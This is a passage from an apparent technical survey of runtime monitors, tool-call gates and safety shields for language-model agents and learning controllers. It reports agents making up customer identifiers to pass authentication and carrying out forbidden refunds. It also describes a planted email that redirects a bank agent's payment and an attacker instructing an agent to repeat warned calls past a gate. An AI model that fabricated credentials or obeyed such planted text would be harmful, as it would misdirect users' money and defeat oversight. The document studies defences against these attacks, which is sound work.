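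Keyword matching can't determine whether a proposition such as "greet the customer warmly" is true. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a labelling function that reads all of the system's inputs and outputs so far, because a single message may not be enough to decide. They prove that their monitor's "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are correct if the labelling function never assigns a false proposition and never omits a relevant true one.

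They then used language models as labelling functions and measured the models' errors on logs from a delivery-planning problem, a text-based cooking game and a simulated science laboratory.

| Labelling model | Delivery planning | Cooking game | Science laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
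| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues describe the models as highly effective at labelling. That description fits the cooking and laboratory results better than the delivery results, where about one label in five was wrong and a larger model did not help. One possible reason is that the delivery rules depend on which parts of a truck are free, and a reader has to work that out from all the earlier loading and unloading.

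Even when each label is highly accurate, many runs can contain an error. If errors were independent, a model with 98% accuracy would label all 50 propositions in a run correctly only about 36% of the time. Many labeling errors don't affect the verdict, but a single false approval can decide it.

Language models still worked better when they only labelled events for a formal monitor than when they judged the whole log. Alamdari and colleagues gave models a log and rules in English and asked which actions broke which rules. Small models that only supplied labels matched or outperformed the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help, which suggests that they had more trouble with the order of events than with recognising them. The comparison somewhat favours the monitor, because the correct answers came from the same monitor running on perfect labels.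 The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

Because labels can be wrong, Alamdari and colleagues reset the monitor to the original formula after either final verdict. Otherwise, one false alarm would leave it reporting "violated" forever. This reset does not work for (¬transfer) W approval. An approval satisfies the formula and triggers a reset, so the monitor then requires a second approval and reports a violation when the transfer occurs, even though the run followed the rule. For a rule of this kind, the monitor should reset only after a violation.

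### Where the payee came from

Even with perfect labels, the type of action may be the wrong thing to check. Kekatos and colleagues compare two AgentDojo runs that consist of the same three calls.

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | returns an invoice from a supplier | returns an email with a planted request to "pay the March difference" |
| `get_transactions` | returns past payments, including some to the supplier's account | returns the same past payments |
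| `send_money` | pays the supplier's account | pays an account that appears only in the email |

A rule about the order of calls gives both runs the same verdict. The difference is the provenance of the account number, meaning where the agent got it. Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the approval condition with a condition on the payee:

```
G ∀p ( transfer(p) → O known_payee(p) )
```

A payee is known if it appeared earlier in the run as the sender or recipient in account data. On the banking tasks, the generic rule about moving money flagged 11 of 25 benign runs (44%), and the payee rule flagged 6 (24%). Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email, which flags messages to addresses outside the user's directory, had a smaller effect, reducing alarms on benign runs from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

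With only 25 benign banking runs, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Kekatos and colleagues also pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models. The payee rule removed a false alarm in 75 of these runs and added none, and they report a very small p-value. The payee rule could not have added any, because it can only flag transfers that the generic rule also flags. The pooled runs do show that the reduction in false alarms is not limited to GPT-4o, but whether the payee rule is better depends on how many detections it loses.

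Untrusted text can defeat a naive provenance check, because text from strangers is part of the trace from which the check takes its history. The defence is to accept a value only if it came back in answer to a lookup that the agent itself issued:

```
known_payee(p)  if and only if  O ( lookup(t) ∧ X result(t, p) )
```

Here t links a lookup to its result. The formula requires the result to be the next event, so a system that runs several lookups at once has to match each lookup to its result by an identifier instead. The component that executes the lookups should record both the lookup and the result, because the agent's account of its lookups would be no more reliable than the text it has read.

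In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, this version stopped every manipulation they tried. It flagged the same 403 successful banking attacks as the naive version, and the same number of benign runs. The two versions therefore can't be told apart on ordinary records, so a developer has to test with deliberately misleading content to find out which one a product contains.

The defence does not cover an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or who controls the tool that answers it. A genuine lookup shows where an account number came from, but not whether the user owes that payee money. Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions: a trusted contact must have existed before the session began, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must need explicit confirmation. They could not test these conditions because the benchmarks lack the necessary fields.

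### Twelve fields to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in a trace. Most of the examples in the right-hand column use the bank agent.

| Field | A check that needs it |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | The approval is less than 24 hours old. |
| `actor` | The user gave the approval, not the agent. |
| `tool` | Only the bank's own tool makes payments. |
| `action` | The rule covers every transfer, whichever tool makes it. |
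| `object` | An approval to delete one file does not cover another. |
| `recipient` | The payee is the one the user approved. |
| `source` | The account number came from a lookup and not from an email. |
| `approval_id` | Each approval covers only one transfer. |
| `session_id` | The payee was known before this session. |
| `state_before` | The door was locked before the agent acted. |
| `state_after` | The door is locked again afterwards. |
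| `trust_domain` | Account data counts as evidence, but message text does not. |

The three attack benchmarks record the tool and the action, and some of their runs identify the object or the recipient. They have no real timestamps, approval or session identifiers, states or trust domains. All twelve values are available when the agent calls a tool, so recording them takes little work at that point and may be impossible later. An `approval_id` column will still be empty if the product never asks the user to approve anything.

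If the rule limits an amount, the record also has to include that amount. None of the twelve fields is specifically for amounts, so a developer whose approvals cover "up to 200 euros" has to keep the call's arguments as well.

### Agents that share no single log

The discussion so far has assumed one log with one order of events. When several agents work at the same time and exchange messages, an agent can make a decision without having any information about an event that has already happened. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from software development. A TestRunner agent tests a proposed change to a program, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer agent decides whether to merge it. The TestRunner reports that the required tests passed. It then runs another test, which fails, and sends an update. The Committer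 makes its decision while the update is still on its way.

A monitor that reads one central log, ordered by sending time, would find the failure before the decision and block the merge. The Committer cannot apply that rule, because it has not received the failure. Bollig's rules refer only to events in the causal past of the decision, meaning the Committer's own earlier events and any events whose effects have reached it through a chain of messages. The part of the merge rule that concerns tests is:

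```
@TestRunner.candidate = candidate
∧ @TestRunner( (status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S (status = passed) )
```

The prefix `@TestRunner` refers to the latest TestRunner event in the Committer's causal past. The operator S, "since", requires that the tests passed at some point and that the status has been neither "failed" nor "pending" since then. The first line requires the test result and the merge proposal to be for the same version of the change, so a pass for an older version does not count. The full rule has a matching pair of conditions for the security scan.

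To evaluate the rule, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list with one counter per agent. Suppose the TestRunner's events are as follows.

| TestRunner event | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | It receives the change. |
| 2 | It sets the status to "pending". |
| 3 | It sets the status to "passed". |
| 4 | It sends its report. |
| 5 | It sets the status to "failed". |
| 6 | It sends the update. |

The report carries the counter value 4, the version under test, and the truth value of each part of the rule at that event. When the Committer receives it, it compares the 4 with its own counter for the TestRunner, which is still 0, and copies the newer information. When the merge proposal arrives, the counter is still 4 and the stored status condition is true, so the rule permits the merge. The condition becomes false once the update with the value 6 arrives. If messages arrive out of order, an older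 one can't overwrite newer information because its counter is lower.

Bollig proves that the value each agent computes in this way equals the value the logic's definition gives the rule at that event. He checks the central theorem with the proof assistant Lean. The proof assumes that every message carries the sender's current monitoring data, that the receiver gets it unchanged, and that the stored values match the agents' real state. It does not cover an agent that sends false data, just as the provenance defence does not cover a forged lookup.

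In Bollig's measurements, the complete merge rule took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, not counting the time to encode and transmit the data. This is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. The rule also added 1.2 kilobytes to each message, and the added data grows with the number of agents. In a separate test with a fixed rule, it grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

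The permitted merge still adds a change with a failing test to the program. The Committer followed its rule given the information it had, so a team that finds this unacceptable has to change the workflow. For example, the Committer could ask both reviewers for a final report and wait for their replies before deciding.

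## Checking tool calls before they run

When a gate refuses a tool call, the agent has to find a permitted way to finish its task. Published success rates at this differ sharply, partly because the terms "gate" and "verifier" cover very different things across the tests.

### One call through the gate

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues whose rule language was described earlier, checks each tool call as the language model generates it. In their example, from the online shop in τ-bench, a customer named Sofia Li gives her order number and asks to return a digital camera. Under the shop's instructions, the agent must first identify every customer by email address or by name and postcode. An agent monitored by DynaGuard, a language model that checks actions against plain-English rules, opened the order immediately and disclosed its details without identifying her.

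In the notation used so far, Agent-C's rule is:

```
G ∀o ( order_details(o) → exists(o) ∧ O ∃e ( lookup(e) returned owner(o) ) )
```

Here o is an order number and e is an email address. The values of `exists(o)` and `owner(o)` come from the shop's database when the call is proposed. The formula covers only identification by email, so a complete version also needs a case for customers who give a name and postcode.

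The gate handles a proposed call in five steps.

1. It parses the model's output with a grammar for tool calls and extracts the tool's name and arguments. It also checks that each argument has the right type and that none is missing.
2. It queries the tool state. The developers of each tool supply read-only functions for this purpose, and Agent-C runs the ones that the rules need for this tool. For an order, they return its owner and whether it exists.
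3. It appends the call and the queried facts to the recorded prefix. The call has no result yet, because it has not run.
4. It translates the rules and the extended prefix into first-order logic and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. Such a solver searches for values that make a formula true. Here, it has to determine whether any finite continuation of the prefix satisfies the rules.
5. If such a continuation exists, the call runs and Agent-C records its result. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a fixed number of failures, it puts an error message into the model's next prompt.

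Suppose Sofia's agent makes four proposals in a row.

| Proposed call | What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| open Sofia's order | no earlier lookup | refuse |
| look up Sofia's email address | no rule restricts this call | execute; the result is Sofia's customer number |
| open Sofia's order | the earlier lookup returned the order's owner | execute |
| open another customer's order | the earlier lookup returned someone else | refuse |

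The gate blocks the first proposal because no later event could put a lookup before it. The test in step 4 thus corresponds to the "violated" verdict of a three-valued monitor.

How Agent-C gets a replacement for a rejected call depends on the developer's access to the model. With open-weight models, it can rewind the generation to an earlier point in the same call, such as the tool's name, and make the rejected choice less likely. Companies that sell access to closed models do not expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. Both achieved 100% conformance, but the model completed 36.5% of shop tasks when the prompt was sent again, compared with 42.1% with rewinding, and its output rose from 359 to 600 tokens per model invocation.

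### What Agent-C guarantees

Kamath and colleagues prove two results about Agent-C that hold for any model and any prompt. First, if some finite continuation of the trace satisfies the rules before Agent-C allows a call, some finite continuation still satisfies them afterwards. Second, if a session ends with the marker `End_safe`, its complete trace satisfies the rules.

For rules about the past, the result about single calls guarantees that a forbidden call never runs. The result is weaker for rules about the future, because the formula does not constrain later tool states. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and another allows closing a file only while the disk has free space. Agent-C lets the agent open a file on a full disk because space might become free later, whereas a shield would have to account for the possibility that the disk stays full.

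The guarantee also depends on how the rules are written. The shop allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Agent-C's rule accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". The rule does not check who owns the gift card, although Kamath and colleagues describe it as a faithful translation. Unless the refund tool rejects the card, an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card and still conform fully. If rules contradict each other, no trace satisfies them and the gate refuses everything. A developer can detect this before deployment by testing the empty trace.

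The state queries have to return correct answers, and those answers have to remain correct until the call runs. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tool state. In a real shop, the warehouse might ship an order after the gate confirms that it is pending but before the agent's cancellation arrives. To prevent this, the database has to repeat the check in the same transaction that makes the change.

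Kamath and colleagues gave the Z3 solver two minutes per query, and their algorithm executes a call only if Z3 finds the formula satisfiable. If Z3 runs out of time, the algorithm blocks the call, even if it was harmless. This is less dangerous than a wrong answer from Z3, which could let a forbidden call through.

Finally, the guarantee covers only what passes through the tool interface. Agent-C's trace contains tool calls, their results and the queried facts, but no messages. The gate therefore cannot check whether the email address in a lookup came from the customer, or whether the agent's reply reveals something it should not. To track approvals, Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the user has agreed to an action. The call shows only that the agent reported an approval, and an agent that misread the conversation could report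 one that the user never gave.

### Sessions that end with something left undone

A rule such as "after opening a file, close it" creates an obligation that the agent may never meet. Agent-C checks for unmet obligations when the model produces ordinary text instead of a tool call, which ends the session. It appends `End_safe` to the trace and uses the solver to check whether the extended trace satisfies the rules. If the agent has closed the file, the session ends normally and the user receives the text.

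If the file is still open, Agent-C ends the session with a different marker, `End_error`, returns no text, and leaves the file open. The guarantee that a whole session satisfies the rules applies only to sessions that end with `End_safe`. The shop rules that Kamath and colleagues discuss concern what must happen before a call, so the perfect conformance they report is not much of a test of how Agent-C handles pending obligations.

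Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe a gate called ContrAgent in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. It compiles each rule into a finite automaton in advance, so it needs no solver at run time. While an obligation is pending, the rule is "active" and the gate blocks no calls because of it. If the session ends before the obligation is met, the verdict becomes "fail".

ContrAgent's rules also have a separate part for what the agent may assume about its surroundings. For example, a refund rule can assume that the authorisation service supplies valid limits and require the agent to stay within them. The log then shows whether the service or the agent was at fault. A rule can also compare a tool-call argument with a fact carried through the session, such as the caller's identity. If the shop's login system sets the identity, the agent no longer has to work out who Sofia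 is from her messages.

Neither gate can make a language model produce the missing call. A developer could keep the session open and return the unmet obligation to the model as an error message, with a limit on the number of attempts. Ordinary code could also perform the missing action, as an edit automaton does when it inserts an action. This works for closing a file, because the trace contains the file's name, but not for answering a customer's question.

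### Conformance and completed tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks (115 retail and 50 airline) and on 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. Conformance, the share of runs without a rule violation, rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may break fewer rules without a gate.

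These averages combine ordinary and adversarial tasks, but the results for the two differed greatly. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93% of ordinary shop tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones, and it completed the harmful request in 5 of the 17. In one adversarial task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. The model tried to make the refund, even though its prompt contained the rule against it. With Agent-C, neither model completed any harmful request.

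Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule. Kamath and colleagues report that it rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Their separate results for the shop and the airline follow.

| Model and setting | Conformance, no gate | Utility, no gate | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
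| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Weighting these figures by the number of tasks gives lower averages than those reported. They rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The gains are small either way, and the airline gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less than one task in 50. The definition also favours the gate somewhat, because it counts a task as a failure if the agent completes it by breaking a rule. The results are good evidence that a strict gate need not reduce the number of properly completed tasks, but weaker evidence that it increases the number.

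Weaker models gained more. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks, including two other safeguards.

| Safeguard | Shop conformance | Shop utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

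Each AgentSpec rule applies to a single step and has a trigger, such as a call to the refund tool, a condition on the current context, and a response, such as rejecting the call. These rules are easy to read and suit limits that depend only on the call itself, such as a maximum refund. They can enforce a requirement about earlier events only if the context already summarises those events, for example with a "customer identified" flag. Someone has to write the code that sets the flag, and if the flag does not record which customer the agent identified, the agent could access anyone's order. Kamath and colleagues add that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the tool state, such as the recorded owner of an order.

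The comparison is limited because Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and more experienced users might have written better ones. They also left AgentSpec and DynaGuard out of the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, reasoning that neither can guarantee conformance. In the airline tests, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more tasks properly with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, but about a fifth of all runs under AgentSpec broke a rule.

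Agent-C also takes time. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average, compared with 409 under AgentSpec and 333 without a safeguard.

### Warning the agent or ending the run

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested gates that respond to violations with different degrees of force. Their rule language applies temporal logic to a finite list of tool calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position. Rules can require a call, set the order of calls, limit their number or restrict their arguments. They can also contain variables, as in "the agent processes every number that the first tool returned".

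Before each call, the gate appends the proposed call to the prefix and checks the rules that a prefix can refute. A rule such as "the agent eventually cites a source" can't be refuted until the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if at least one prefix can violate it permanently, but an enforceable rule can still be violated in ways the gate can't block. For example, their `Before(search, answer)` is enforceable because the gate can block an answer that comes before any search. But the rule also requires both calls to occur, so a run with neither violates it at the end.

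The experiment used twelve kinds of task, such as loops and branches, at five levels of difficulty. The tools did simple arithmetic under names such as `tool_a`, so a model could not guess the procedure from the names. Seven models each completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

- no gate
- block-and-warn, which blocks a violating call and tells the model why
- soft-block, which also blocks the call, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

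The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of runs had no violations. Accuracy is the share of runs with the correct final answer.

| Model | Compliance: no gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Accuracy: no gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
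| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez report that it also raised accuracy by 0.019 on average, but accuracy rose for only two models and fell for the other five. They also write that forced termination was the worst setting for four models, but in their own results it ranks last for three models on compliance and for five on accuracy.

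DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results suggest why enforcing the rules can reduce accuracy. Without a gate, the model satisfied only 15% of the rules about the full sequence of calls, yet 94% of its answers were correct. Elkoussy and Perez had derived the rules from a model solution to each task, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had evidently found other orders that worked. Blocking those orders probably disrupted a working method. A rule should impose an order only where the order matters. In a hospital, for example, it may matter enough to justify some loss of accuracy.

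Block-and-warn lets the model override a warning. If the model's next call has exactly the same name and arguments, the gate treats the repeat as deliberate and executes it. Across all seven models, 3,224 of 135,223 enforcement events (about 2.4%) ended with the model repeating the call. This low rate is reassuring for honest mistakes, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can plant an instruction to repeat any call that receives a warning. For irreversible actions such as transfers, a developer should remove the override or require a person to confirm it.

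Ending the run can itself cause harm. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and the gate stops it before the matching deposit, the money is missing from both. Elkoussy and Perez avoided this problem by using tools that change nothing, and they acknowledge that a real system may need to undo earlier steps or call in a person. Separately, they use the same compliance score to train a model.

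### The "verifier tax"

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reached a far more pessimistic conclusion about blocking. They tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the same 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks. Each model was tested in three setups: calling tools directly, with a planner and a general verifier, and with a planner and a verifier whose prompt also contained the shop's or airline's rules. They ran each task three times per model and setup, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

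They distinguished safe success, in which the agent reaches the right result without breaking a rule, from unsafe success. Safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. After a rejection, agents completed the task in at most 21% of cases, and in almost none of the complex shop tasks. The verifiers also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, the "tax" in the title.

The verifier's most quoted result will probably be its interception rate of up to 94%, but it is unclear whether this is a percentage of actions or of episodes. Sah and colleagues write in the abstract that the verifier can intercept up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in the introduction that it intercepts such actions in up to 94% of episodes. They define the frequency of interventions as the percentage of episodes with at least one rejection, which supports the version in the introduction.

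The share of episodes with an intervention cannot serve as a detection rate. If each episode contained ten forbidden calls and the verifier stopped one, it would have intervened in 100% of episodes but intercepted only 10% of the forbidden calls. Some interventions may not involve a forbidden call at all, since Sah and colleagues also count errors from the environment, such as a call in an invalid format.

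Unlike Agent-C's solver, the verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt, so it could make the same mistakes. The agent had three attempts per turn, and if the verifier rejected all three, the last proposal ran anyway. Sah and colleagues did this to keep episodes moving, and they counted any resulting violation as unsafe. Their results therefore apply to a small model checking its own work, with temporary rejections. They did not test a strict deterministic gate, which would have kept refusing.

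The recovery rate also reflects task difficulty, because harder tasks probably lead to more rejections. Some of the episodes that failed after a rejection would have failed anyway. Isolating the effect of blocking would require comparing the same tasks with and without it.

The experiments by Kamath and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. With Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, Agent-C raised the share of shop tasks completed within the rules from 11.3% to 42.1%. With Qwen3-32B, the language-model judge DynaGuard lowered that share from 25.5% to 9.6% on the same tasks. Blocking can therefore raise or lower the share, depending partly on how accurate the check is and how the agent responds to a refusal. The figures from the two research groups are not directly comparable because the models, turn limits and definitions of a violation differ.

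Sah and colleagues found that most unsafe successes came from agents that made up a customer identifier to get past authentication. A gate can stop this with a provenance check that accepts only customer numbers from an earlier lookup. The agent could still make up the email address for the lookup, and if that address happens to belong to the order's owner, Agent-C's rule would accept it. Preventing that requires a record of what the customer typed.

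### New prompts

A gate's main advantage over testing is that it doesn't require anyone to anticipate the prompt. A new jailbreak may change which calls the model proposes, but the gate applies the same check to every call. A strict gate therefore enforces the rules it encodes even on untested prompts, as long as every call passes through it and the labels, state queries and solver are correct.

This coverage extends only to what the rules specify. If Sofia owns two cameras and the agent returns the wrong one, every call may still satisfy the authentication and refund rules. A gate that checks only tool calls also cannot stop the agent from misinforming her about the return deadline. An agent can also follow the rules without helping anyone, because one that never calls a tool breaks no rule about what must come before a call. Under Agent-C, Qwen3-32B broke none of the encoded shop rules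 but failed to complete nearly half of the ordinary tasks.

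## Synthesizing a shield for a neural policy

Unlike the bank agent, the water tank has no action that is always safe, so its shield has to correct the valve while the level still looks normal. Shield synthesis calculates in advance how early the shield must make that correction and which actions are still safe.

### The safety game

Synthesis treats the run as a game between the controller, which chooses actions, and the environment, which responds in any way the environment model allows. The controller wins if the run never reaches an unsafe state. The environment counts as an opponent even when it is a physical system with no goals, such as a tank, because the guarantee has to cover every response the model allows, including the worst.

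A smaller version of the tank is easy to solve by hand. Its safe levels are the whole numbers from 1 to 6. In each step, an open valve raises the level by 0, 1 or 2, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 or 1. A new valve setting takes effect one step after the controller chooses it. A state therefore consists of the level and the current valve setting, so 12 states have a safe level. From (4, open), for example, choosing "close" leads to (4, closed), (5, closed) or (6, closed), because the valve stays open for one more step.

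The algorithm starts with all the safe states. It then repeatedly removes every state from which no action is certain to stay in the remaining set:

```
W₀    =  the safe states
Wₖ₊₁  =  { s in Wₖ : for some action a, Next(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ }
```

Here Next(s, a) is the set of all states that can follow s after action a. The algorithm stops when a pass removes nothing, which must happen eventually if the number of states is finite. The remaining set W is the winning region, the states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe whatever the modelled environment does. It is the largest set that satisfies the fixed-point equation:

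```
W  =  { s : s is safe and, for some action a, Next(s, a) ⊆ W }
```

For the small tank, the first pass removes three states. The level can rise to 7 from (5, open) and to 8 from (6, open), and it can fall to 0 from (1, closed). In all three states, a new valve setting would come too late. The second pass removes nothing, so the winning region has nine states. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in the winning region.

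| Current state | Permitted choices | Why the shield forbids the other choice |
|---|---|---|
| (1, open) | open | "Close" could lead to (1, closed). |
| (2, open) | open, close | |
| (3, open) | close | "Open" could lead to (5, open). |
| (4, open) | close | "Open" could lead to (5, open) or (6, open). |
| (2, closed) | open | "Close" could lead to (1, closed). |
| (3, closed) | open, close | |
| (4, closed) | open, close | |
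| (5, closed) | close | "Open" could lead to (5, open). |
| (6, closed) | close | "Open" could lead to (5, open) or (6, open). |

A monitor that checks only the level raises no alarm at (5, open), even though the controller no longer has an action that is guaranteed to prevent an overflow one step later.

A short induction proves that the shield keeps the run safe. The run starts in the winning region, which contains only safe states. In every state of the region, at least one action leads only to states in the region, and the shield permits only such actions. The next state is therefore also in the region, whichever permitted action the policy chooses. The proof makes no assumption about how the policy chooses, so it holds for a trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator.

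The same reasoning shows that the shield forbids no more than it has to. From any state that the algorithm removed, the environment can respond to every action by moving to an unsafe state or to a state removed earlier, so it can eventually force a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues call this property minimal interference and prove it for their shields. For each forbidden action, they construct an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which taking the action creates a non-zero probability of a later violation, whatever the learner does afterwards.

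The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the environment model. If that model allows a stronger inflow than the real pump can deliver, the shield forbids actions that would have been harmless.

When the rule refers to earlier events, the game must also track them. Alshiekh and colleagues combine an automaton for the rule with an automaton for the environment, so each game state records the state of both. Their 100-litre tank with its three-second valve rule gives a game with 602 states, most of them winning, and synthesis took less than a second. They solved the game with the method from Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues' 2015 paper on shields for circuits.

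### A pump stronger than the model

Suppose the real pump can raise the small tank's level by 3 in one step, while the model allows at most 2. At (4, open), the shield permits only "close". The valve stays open for one more step, the level rises to 7, and the tank overflows even though the shield worked as designed. The error can also show earlier, at (2, open), where the shield permits "open" and a rise of 3 leads to (5, open), a state the shield was supposed to make unreachable.

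Repeating the synthesis with the corrected model reveals a bigger problem, because it removes every state in eight passes. The first pass now also removes (4, open). The second removes (1, open), because "open" could lead to (4, open) and "close" could lead to (1, closed). Without (1, open), no action is certain to be safe at (2, closed) either, and the removals continue in this way.

An empty winning region means no controller can guarantee safety for this tank with this pump. An engineer who learns this before deployment can still change the hardware. One more level of capacity is enough, because with safe levels from 1 to 7, ten of the 14 states are winning.

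How a shield acts once the environment departs from its model depends on how the shield was built. Alshiekh and colleagues promise safety only in environments that fit the model, so they merge all situations outside it into a single "paradise state", from which the controller always wins. Taken literally, their construction then permits every action, including those the shield would have forbidden a moment earlier. Entering the paradise state proves that the model is wrong, so a developer should use it to trigger an alarm and an emergency procedure.

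*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a different approach in TempestPy, a Python library for adding shields to learning agents. TempestPy looks up the current state at every step. If no action there is acceptable, it permits the actions with the lowest calculated risk. The shield therefore keeps restricting the policy after an event the model didn't predict, but it still uses risks calculated from that faulty model.

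### Filtering actions or correcting them

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the policy choose first and replaces the action only if it is forbidden. At (3, open), a pre-shield offers the policy only "close", while a post-shield changes a proposed "open" to "close". Both shields can use the same winning region, in which case they give the same safety guarantee.

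A pre-shield needs a policy that can choose from a changing list of actions, usually by masking some of the network's outputs. A post-shield can protect a finished network that has no information about the shield, including one bought from a supplier, but the shield's designer has to decide which permitted action replaces a forbidden one. Alshiekh and colleagues use an arbitrary but fixed replacement, or let the policy rank several actions and execute the highest-ranked safe one. TempestPy leaves the choice to the user, who might choose braking, the lowest-risk action, or the safe action with the highest expected reward. Any permitted replacement preserves safety, but a poor one can slow the task down.

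Standard learning algorithms still converge when a shield is added during training. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges on this one. Their argument assumes that the learner can observe the shield's state and that the rule for choosing replacement actions does not change over time.

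In real-time systems, waiting can also lead to a violation. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a light that, once switched on, must stay on for at least one and at most five time units. When five units have passed, a post-shield cannot detect whether the system was just about to switch the light off, so it has to act at that moment, even though the system has not yet made a mistake. The paper's definition of unnecessary interference for timed shields therefore excludes states in which any further delay would leave the winning region.

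Timed shields can also be synthesized to guarantee recovery. After correcting a fault, such a shield returns full control to the system within a finite or a fixed time, provided the fault is of a kind the designers modelled. The basic safety guarantee does not include recovery, so a shield can keep the tank safe forever by correcting a bad network again and again.

### Learning with a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or, in the larger world, a moving opponent. In the smaller world, it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Synthesizing the shield took 2 seconds for one world and 0.6 seconds for the other. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

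The details of the correction affected what the robots learned. In the larger world, the robot found the best path in only one of the shielded settings, where it ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield rejected one. Robots that proposed a single action or were penalized for rejected ones settled on worse paths.

In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the tank experiment, shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so in much less time. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without noticeably changing the learner's score.

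These results show what a shield can do when it has accurate information. The grid-world models were exact. In Seaquest, the network received only the screen images, but the shield received the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A shield on a physical submarine would need reliable sensors to measure all three.

### A program and an invariant for continuous systems

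The algorithm for safety games works on a finite set of states, but the angle and speed of a pendulum are real numbers. An engineer can divide their ranges into cells and treat each cell as a state. If the cells are large, the model has to allow so many possible next states that the winning region may become very small or empty. Shrinking the cells quickly makes the number of states unmanageable.

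*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) avoids cells by finding a simple program that is easier to verify than the network. The method has four steps.

1. **Imitate the network.** The user specifies the form of the program, for example a weighted sum of the pendulum's angle η and angular velocity ω. A random search adjusts the weights until the program's actions resemble the network's, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states. For a pendulum that must stay within 90 degrees of upright, the result was −12.05η − 5.87ω.
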